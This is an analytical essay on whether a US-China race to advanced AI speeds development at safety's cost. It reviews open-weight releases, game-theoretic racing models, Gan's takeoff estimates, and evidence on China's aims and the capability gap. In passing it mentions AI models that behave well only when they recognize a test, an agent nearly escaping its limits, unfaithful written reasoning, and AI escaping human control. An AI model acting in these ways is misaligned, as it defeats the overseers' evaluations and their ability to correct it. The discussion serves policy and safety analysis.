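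Many people used these releases. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers, according to The Decoder. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, put the Chinese share at 41% over the year to July 2026. The releases have continued since then, and in November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world.

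Downloads show that people use the models, but not what other developers learned from them. DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of shared knowledge. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published a paper on its method along with the weights. The paper explained that a model could learn to reason through trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, with few worked solutions written by people. Engineers at Hugging Face began an open reproduction within days. Other developers learned from the models directly. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face (existing models trained further for a particular use) were based on Chinese models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, mention Nvidia's Nemotron in connection with training on DeepSeek's outputs, so American companies learn from Chinese models as well.

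Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) points out, however, that developers of open-weight models mostly keep their training data and code to themselves. Others can run and alter the finished model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

Companies may also stop being open when it no longer suits them. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a Chinese blog post by FuneralAI, describes open release as a way for lagging laboratories to win allies against the leaders. More than 270 companies and organizations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models when Washington considered restricting them after K3's release. FuneralAI doubts that so many would have defended a closed model. But a laboratory that gets ahead needs allies less. Meta, long the main American developer of open-weight models, switched to a closed one in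 April 2026, partly because other laboratories had used its designs without permission. Governments may also intervene. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert note that open-source technology would receive approval automatically.

### Racing through the uncertain years

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could make the world more stable. Her chapter, "Racing Toward Clarity," appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each government knows that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close its rivals are.

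The argument builds on Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma. When a state can't tell whether its rival's new capability is for defense or attack, it assumes the worst and arms itself, which frightens the rival. Each side may think it safer to strike early than to face a stronger enemy later. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI may be worse in this respect, because analysts can count missiles in satellite images but can't judge from them how good a program is.

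Faster development would shorten this period, and Kreps expects AGI itself to help afterwards. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for example to estimate how a blockade would affect politics in the other country. She proposes that governments and companies build their own simulators, rather than rely on a single system under the United Nations, and agree on common ways to test them and present the results. If rivals had similar forecasts of where a move would lead, they would be less likely to misread each other.

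Kreps assumes moderate transparency, enough for governments and competing companies to follow test results and the scale of training. She acknowledges that this condition is hard to meet, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and China might prefer secrecy. She suggests that outsiders could monitor computing power and energy use without intrusive inspections, and that open-weight models would also help.

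Moving faster may not reduce the total danger if it makes each year more dangerous. If the uncertain period lasts ten years with a 1% chance of a catastrophic crisis each year, the total risk is almost 10%. A race that halves the period but doubles the yearly risk leaves the total about the same, and if it triples the yearly risk, the total rises to 14%. Kreps's case therefore depends on keeping the race transparent, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely.

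Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress since then has been closer to his forecast. If AGI is that near, racing can remove only a year or two of uncertainty, and governments have much less time to agree on common tests.

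### Knowledge about safety

Competing companies solve the problems they are rewarded for solving. Customers notice whether a model writes working programs and what it costs, and public leaderboards rank models on such skills. Customers also notice some safety problems, such as invented facts or leaks of their own data. But they have little reason to care about harm to outsiders, so rivalry will produce much less knowledge about that harm unless courts, regulators or the public penalize companies for it.

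Defenders of competition can reply that safety research and capability research often overlap. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on human preferences in 2017, partly as safety research. The method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, so every competitor had a reason to improve it. This is a good reply for everyday misbehavior, but it is less convincing for a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, because the customer sees nothing wrong.

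Another reply builds on Amodei's point that researchers can't learn much about dangerous behavior from weak models. Competition produces stronger models sooner, so researchers get evidence about that behavior earlier. The danger also arrives earlier, so competition helps only if researchers have enough time between seeing a problem and having to solve it.

Knowledge about capabilities spreads more easily than knowledge about safety. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Safety knowledge includes many failures that don't show in the finished product, such as a test that missed a problem or an agent that nearly escaped its limits. Rivals learn of these only if the company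 discloses them, which may embarrass it, attract regulators or reveal how its systems work. Xiao argues that rivalry between states also makes such sharing politically sensitive and leaves blind spots about risk. Military laboratories have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

Some companies share this knowledge while competing, so competition does not always suppress bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, and OpenAI has disclosed cases of worrying behavior in its own models. But both are American companies that answer to the same courts and press, and such an exchange is much harder to arrange with a laboratory in a rival country.

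The defenders' best evidence may be the Chinese open-weight models. Outside researchers can examine the inner workings of these models, which they usually can't do with American frontier models. DeepSeek's R1 also displayed its reasoning in full, while OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers used R1 alongside their own model to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer, and found that it often didn't. A Chinese company's wish to win users thus helped an American company learn about a safety problem that affects both.

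But researchers can do this work only after the release, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hayek's procedure also relies on failure, since firms learn from each other's disappointed expectations. That works well when a mistake ruins one company or wastes one research budget. A chatbot that invents a court case does limited harm and teaches the whole industry something, but an AI system that escapes human control might leave nobody able to use the lesson.

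## The case that racing leads to unsafe haste

A developer that would take its time alone may hurry when a rival is close behind. If the rival reasons the same way, both can end up taking risks that neither wanted. Economists and philosophers have worked out this argument mostly in mathematical models, because they have no completed race to powerful AI to study. The models can't prove that companies or governments behave this way, but they can show what would have to be true for competition to cause a disaster, though these conditions differ from model to model.

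### A leader and a rival willing to gamble

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

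A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That is roughly what Treasury Secretary Bessent implied when he said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. How safe the leader can afford to be depends on what the runner-up would do:

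1. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s, because it values the leader's success at 1 − e and that success comes with probability s.
2. If the runner-up wants to overtake, it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It then wins, and since its AI works with a probability of about s − D, winning is worth about s − D to it.
3. Overtaking therefore pays when s − D is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

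The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of s = min(1, D/e), where 1 is complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win with 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to a defeat worth nothing. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or below, there is no risk. The runner-up doesn't win in any of these cases, but its willingness to gamble is enough to make the leader reduce its safety.

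The formula partly supports the case for a long American lead, since a leader that is further ahead can be safer. But the risk also depends on the runner-up's enmity. If the United States is ahead, this is Beijing's hostility to an American victory, which measures that lengthen the lead may also increase. If the lead doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the risk stays at 40%.

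### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know more or less about each other. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, ability largely decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When it is close to zero, every team abandons precautions altogether. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1:

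| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then have no special reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak does have a reason, and Fernández Domingos and Han report that falling behind had a similar effect on people who played a simplified AI race. A strong team that knows its rival is close also has to cut back on safety.

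More teams usually mean more danger, but not when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. Low enmity can also reverse the usual ranking, making a race in which everyone's capability is public safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

The results on information seem to contradict Sarah Kreps, who expects transparency to calm a race, but the teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another afterwards. They can use the information only to judge how hard they need to compete. Transparency works quite differently in models where rivals watch each other over time.

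### How carelessness spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who decide how careful to be by copying whoever is doing well, rather than by calculating the best choice. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at normal speed. An unsafe one works faster, for example one and a half times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

When the final prize is large and near, the outcome depends on how likely that setback is. Two safe developers share the prize, and two unsafe ones share it sooner but risk losing everything. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, both do better by being safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so others will imitate it unless the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and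 78%, developers come to adopt unsafe practices even though they would all do better if everyone were safe.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle range. Above it, developers take precautions anyway, and below it, the losses from precautions outweigh the gains. But they count only the developers' own gains and losses, and outsiders who might be harmed would want precautions at much lower odds of harm. As the number of competitors rises, the middle range widens until developers never take precautions voluntarily.

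If the prize is far away, income from each step matters more than finishing first, and careful developers do well. Han and colleagues found conditions in which developers would be better off if they took more risks. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for a short race with a large prize. Amodei described this kind of race in September, when he warned that AI had begun helping to build its successors.

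### Racing when everyone shares the danger

People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts this description of nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI. One reason to doubt that it fits AI is that a disaster could ruin the winner along with everyone else. Fear of that disaster might restrain even competitors who don't trust each other.

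Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model when racing leads to unsafe haste. Two firms choose at each moment how fast to develop, while knowledge about safety advances at a steady, slower rate. There is no danger until one firm gets ahead of that knowledge, after which a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

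To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, that safety knowledge advances at half that speed, and that the yearly risk is constant once a firm passes the safe level.

| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe level | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
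| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing can sustain itself |
| Above 10% | Pacing can sustain itself, and endless racing can't |

The 5% is what both firms gain in yearly profit growth if they race together instead of pacing together. The 10% is what a firm gives up if it holds back while its rival races. Between the two, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to pace too. The obstacle is mostly a lack of trust, so an agreement or even a credible announcement could move them from racing to pacing. Below 5%, these wouldn't change their behavior, because the firms are happy to race. The public might not be happy with that, since the firms count only their own lost profits.

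A model by David Tan points the other way. Two rivals decide when to deploy a risky technology, and both bear the cost if it ends in catastrophe. Because they share that cost, it drops out of the comparison that determines when they deploy. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter them, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. The two models differ on whether holding back makes a player safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger. But if a rival will take the same risk a month later, holding back achieves little, and fear of disaster is no longer a reason to wait.

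Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only after release. The longer a firm can work on a model before releasing it, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. This concern is practical because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months.

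*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can stop but never restart. News that one firm has stopped may take time to reach the other. If it travels too slowly, endless racing can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then eventually certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can backfire for a while, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

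### Gan's comparison of 18 months and 69

None of these models estimates how many months sooner a race would bring advanced AI. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three equally strong laboratories divide their computing power among research into stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Research into stronger models shortens the period, which leaves less time to accumulate the safety knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

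The three racing laboratories put half their computing power into research on stronger models and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way. If a common rule held all three to the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25 points. (The points measure accumulated hazard, which is close to a percentage probability only when it is small.) For a racing laboratory it is 8.3 points, which has three parts:

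- 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, since money next year is worth less than money now.
- 0.5 points arise because a laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and its two rivals bear the rest.
- 7.5 points come from the contest, because a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

Removing the contest or the neglect of shared danger separately gives very different worlds:

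| What drives the laboratories | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and neglect of shared danger | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neglect of shared danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the contest is removed before the neglect of shared danger, the risk drops by 63 of the 69 points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If it is removed second, it accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives its private reasons for hurrying three times their proper weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead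 of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average falls to 44%, so the neglect of shared danger becomes the larger cause.

These figures describe a scenario and should not be read as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes are 5% to 10%, though the questions were not about a takeoff at full speed. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that figure. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not how strong it is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce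 the assumed race at any strength of contest.

The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout. By the end, the laboratories would have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start, so they could finish while using almost none of it for research. Investors seem unlikely to pay for this growth for almost six years while the laboratories deliberately hold back, although customers would get better service in the meantime. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

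Most importantly for the rivalry with China, the racers in this model are companies competing for a commercial prize. A government can impose a common rule on companies within its borders, but no one can impose one on both the United States and China. Gan treats restraint between countries in a separate model.

### One careful laboratory

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, above a critical market size, firms race toward AGI even though they should expect to lose by reaching it. Companies often say that they can't slow down alone, but they may have more influence than they think, according to UChicago News' summary of the model, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

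Gan finds a weaker effect. When one of the three laboratories alone adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. On these numbers, voluntary restraint by a company such as Anthropic would reduce the danger but leave most of it in place. Adding laboratories shortens the race and raises the risk. Two laboratories finish in about 28 months with a 53% risk, while four or five finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk.

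### Why complete openness slows the race

In Gan's model, openness slows AI development, provided that every laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities at once. People usually expect openness to speed development up, because everyone can build on everyone else's work.

When all three laboratories publish their research, they work from a shared frontier and none can get ahead. The contest disappears because extra research brings success closer for everyone equally. Publishing also stops the laboratories from neglecting the shared danger. A laboratory that works in secret gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier, while the extra danger falls on all three. If it publishes, its research moves the common finishing date by only a third as much as if all three had made the same effort, and adds a third as much danger. Because benefit and danger shrink in the same proportion, the laboratory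 weighs them as the whole industry would and chooses the pace of the common rule.

Actual releases of AI models are far from this. Companies publish late, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research private. Even most open-weight releases omit the training data and code. Gan also leaves out that published findings reach foreign rivals. If American laboratories published everything while Chinese ones kept some improvements private, the Chinese laboratories would have the American findings as well as their own, and the contest would resume on worse terms for the United States.

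This kind of openness also differs from the public information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where knowing that a rival is close makes a team push harder. Access to the rival's discoveries removes the advantage the team was pushing for.

### When better safety research makes laboratories hurry

Improvements in safety research can lead competing laboratories to move faster, much as people may drive faster in safer cars. Gan modelled a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research. If the laboratories had kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63%. But because speed was now less dangerous, they raised their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk fell only to 66%. Forcing every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, had a larger effect, lowering the risk to 54% even though the laboratories responded by racing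 as hard as they could. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower it to 4%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Their firms can avoid all danger by not getting ahead of safety knowledge, so when that knowledge advances faster, they can pace themselves and still grow almost as quickly as by racing. Gan's laboratories have no such safe speed, and each advance in safety makes haste a little less dangerous without rewarding anyone for going slowly. Fudenberg and Koh also mention a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) of a race to use a risky technology, in which waiting gives the competitors time to learn.

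In Gan's model, better safety research lowers the risk overall, even though it also speeds up the race. The added speed cancels only about a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk, but it is a reason to doubt that safety research can replace a limit on speed.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

More can go wrong in a race between countries than in one between companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn the United States of three dangers. *Against racing to AGI*, an earlier paper by two of the same authors, makes a related case.

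The United States could lose a race to superintelligence, since at most one country can win. By racing, it might also provoke China into a contest that China would otherwise not have entered. This is a good argument against starting a race, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks China is already racing.

A race could also lead to war. Faster military automation leaves less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI is harder to measure than missiles, two governments could both expect to win a fight. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would attack first to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage, including that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that attacking a nuclear power's data centers would be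 extremely dangerous. But they also argue that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders would take the threat more seriously if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

They worry most that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. Racing would leave less time for work on alignment, draw money and people away from it, and make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to cooperate. It would also encourage secrecy, giving outsiders less chance to object. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare officials' likely attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," since a government might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

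Even well-meaning competitors will disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic of them will go first. Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require hostility or a prize, and it would remain a problem even if the rivalry between the US and China ended.

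Rendall and colleagues want both countries to share what they learn about alignment, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States first build up a lead and then use some of it to work on safety, which they think would require a great deal of luck. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and the US government would have to care about alignment once it was ahead. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

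### Whether safety costs speed

Nearly all these arguments depend on the assumption that a careful developer is slower. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability by definition, and Han and colleagues give unsafe developers extra speed. Rendall and colleagues state outright that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, but they cite only one unpublished paper from 2022 in support.

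The assumption is true of some precautions. A model that spends six months in testing reaches customers six months later, and chips that run safety experiments can't train a stronger model at the same time. It is less true of others, such as training on human preferences, which also made chatbots more useful. For faults that customers notice, the trade-off may be small, or fixing them may even help a developer compete, in which case competition does little harm. The trade-off is likely to be larger for rare dangers that customers never see.

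Shifting resources to safety may also delay a laboratory less than the word "race" suggests. In Gan's model, a laboratory that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power lengthens its takeoff only from 18 months to about 22, because returns to research diminish and its computing power keeps growing. On ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead, an American laboratory could move that quarter of its computing power to safety and stay ahead of China, though not ahead of a close American competitor.

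### Whether the winner takes most

The models' results depend even more on how much a competitor gains by coming first. In Gan's calculation, making the contest half as decisive lengthens the race from 18 months to 29 and cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. Making it twice as decisive raises the risk to 81%. Nobody has measured how decisive the real contest is, and that uncertainty alone shifts the estimated risk more than most policies the model can represent.

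A fair amount of evidence suggests that winning the race would not bring a decisive advantage. Leads in AI have been short, and open-weight models have caught up with closed ones within months. Customers can switch to a better model when one appears. Rendall and colleagues note that spies could make even a military advantage short-lived. However, this evidence concerns the AI of the past few years. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

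Companies and governments can also make losing the race less bad by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes that the losers also value. Suppose that enmity is 1, that developers pledge half the prize, and that they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls in effect to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.63. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster drops from 70% to 52%. Bova and colleagues find that developers have the most reason to sign such a promise when the competition is most dangerous. They have to trust the winner to pay, though, and courts might be unable to force a company or country with superintelligence to do so.

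Competitors' beliefs about the size of the prize matter as much as its actual size, because competitors choose their precautions before anyone knows how large it is. A government convinced that winning in AI brings a permanent advantage will accept the risks of racing for it, even if leads in AI later turn out to be brief and worth little.

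## Whether China is racing, and how close it is

Arguments for and against racing usually assume that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Several researchers who study Chinese policy doubt this. If they are right, American companies and officials may be accepting serious risks to beat a rival that has other goals. Chinese companies can approach the frontier even if their government isn't aiming for superintelligence, so how close their models are to American ones is a separate question.

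### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, considers the race for global dominance largely a fiction. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost all the people promoting the strong version of the race story are in the West, and many of them benefit from it through investment or lighter regulation. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

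In April 2026 he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim completed a study of how technology companies have used the rivalry to gain influence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article that draws on the study, gives examples from nearly a decade:

- In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
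- In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

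Zuckerberg's notes for the 2018 hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* collects many similar statements. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, found that industry used the argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. It later wrote that companies were also using the argument to win state support for large-scale AI.

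The companies repeat the argument because it serves their interests, but that doesn't make it false. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to tighten export controls, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to loosen them. The critics have connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, the article discloses, also supported two of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy.

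Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that the story of a race could make itself true. Arbel and Tokson think it could set off a security dilemma, in which each government's investment confirms the other's fears. There is some anecdotal evidence for this. The White House published its AI Action Plan while Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening words about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark can't show that Beijing changed course, but it does show how American language can weaken the people in China who argue for safety.

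### The call for a Manhattan Project

The most ambitious American proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. The original Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

The commission offered almost no evidence that China had a program of this kind. Its report of nearly 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging the United States to build it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but nothing in the report supported his claim. The commission also defined AGI unclearly. It described systems that are at least as good as people, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which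 is closer to superintelligence.

The lack of evidence doesn't prove that China had no such program, since a secret one might leave few public traces. But the United States has overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" and used it to justify a large military buildup. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

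### What Chinese plans say about AGI

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" policy, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, partly to support the economy as the population ages. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the country to a particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is less dramatic than the English one, because it suggests AI with many uses rather than a machine that matches human intelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

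Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were probably inadequate to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major state investment in a Manhattan-style project. Transformer adds that the government had not tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

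Leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) have all said that they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to spend on it than American companies. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

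Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were running several other races, such as one for more efficient models. He had made the same point in the title of an earlier Brookings essay, *China is running multiple AI races*. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) instead sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

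Public plans are good evidence of what Beijing has told its ministries and provinces to do, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was near. Much of the evidence about its advisers' views also predates the rapid progress of 2026. Judged by its officials' public statements, the US government was not racing to AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. The clearest difference between the two countries is that American companies have far more money and chips to put toward building AGI.

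### The gap in months

Trump has claimed an American lead of at least a year, while most published measurements find a shorter one. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the fullest account of its method. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each test task by finding the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. To measure how far behind a Chinese model is, CAISI finds an American model of about the same ability and counts the months between the two releases.

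CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine sets of tasks in five fields, including mathematics, programming and hacking. The model scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

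Other groups use similar methods. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking skills. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a newer Epoch comparison from autumn 2026.

| Measured by | Chinese models | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
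| Epoch AI | The best since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | General | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware projected in late November that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese laboratories were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making their models harder to copy.

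Trump's figure is therefore higher than recent public estimates, but it could still be right. The estimates leave out any stronger models that American companies have not yet released. They also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, which can be less than the time Chinese developers need to catch up. Suppose a Chinese model matches the American frontier of seven months ago, and American models have since improved by 20 points a month while Chinese models improve by only 10. The Chinese developer is then 140 points behind and needs 14 months to reach the present American frontier. If American progress has sped up as much as Amodei believes, the lead could be longer than the measured gap. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check this, and Trump has not explained his figure.

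### Why scores can look nearly equal

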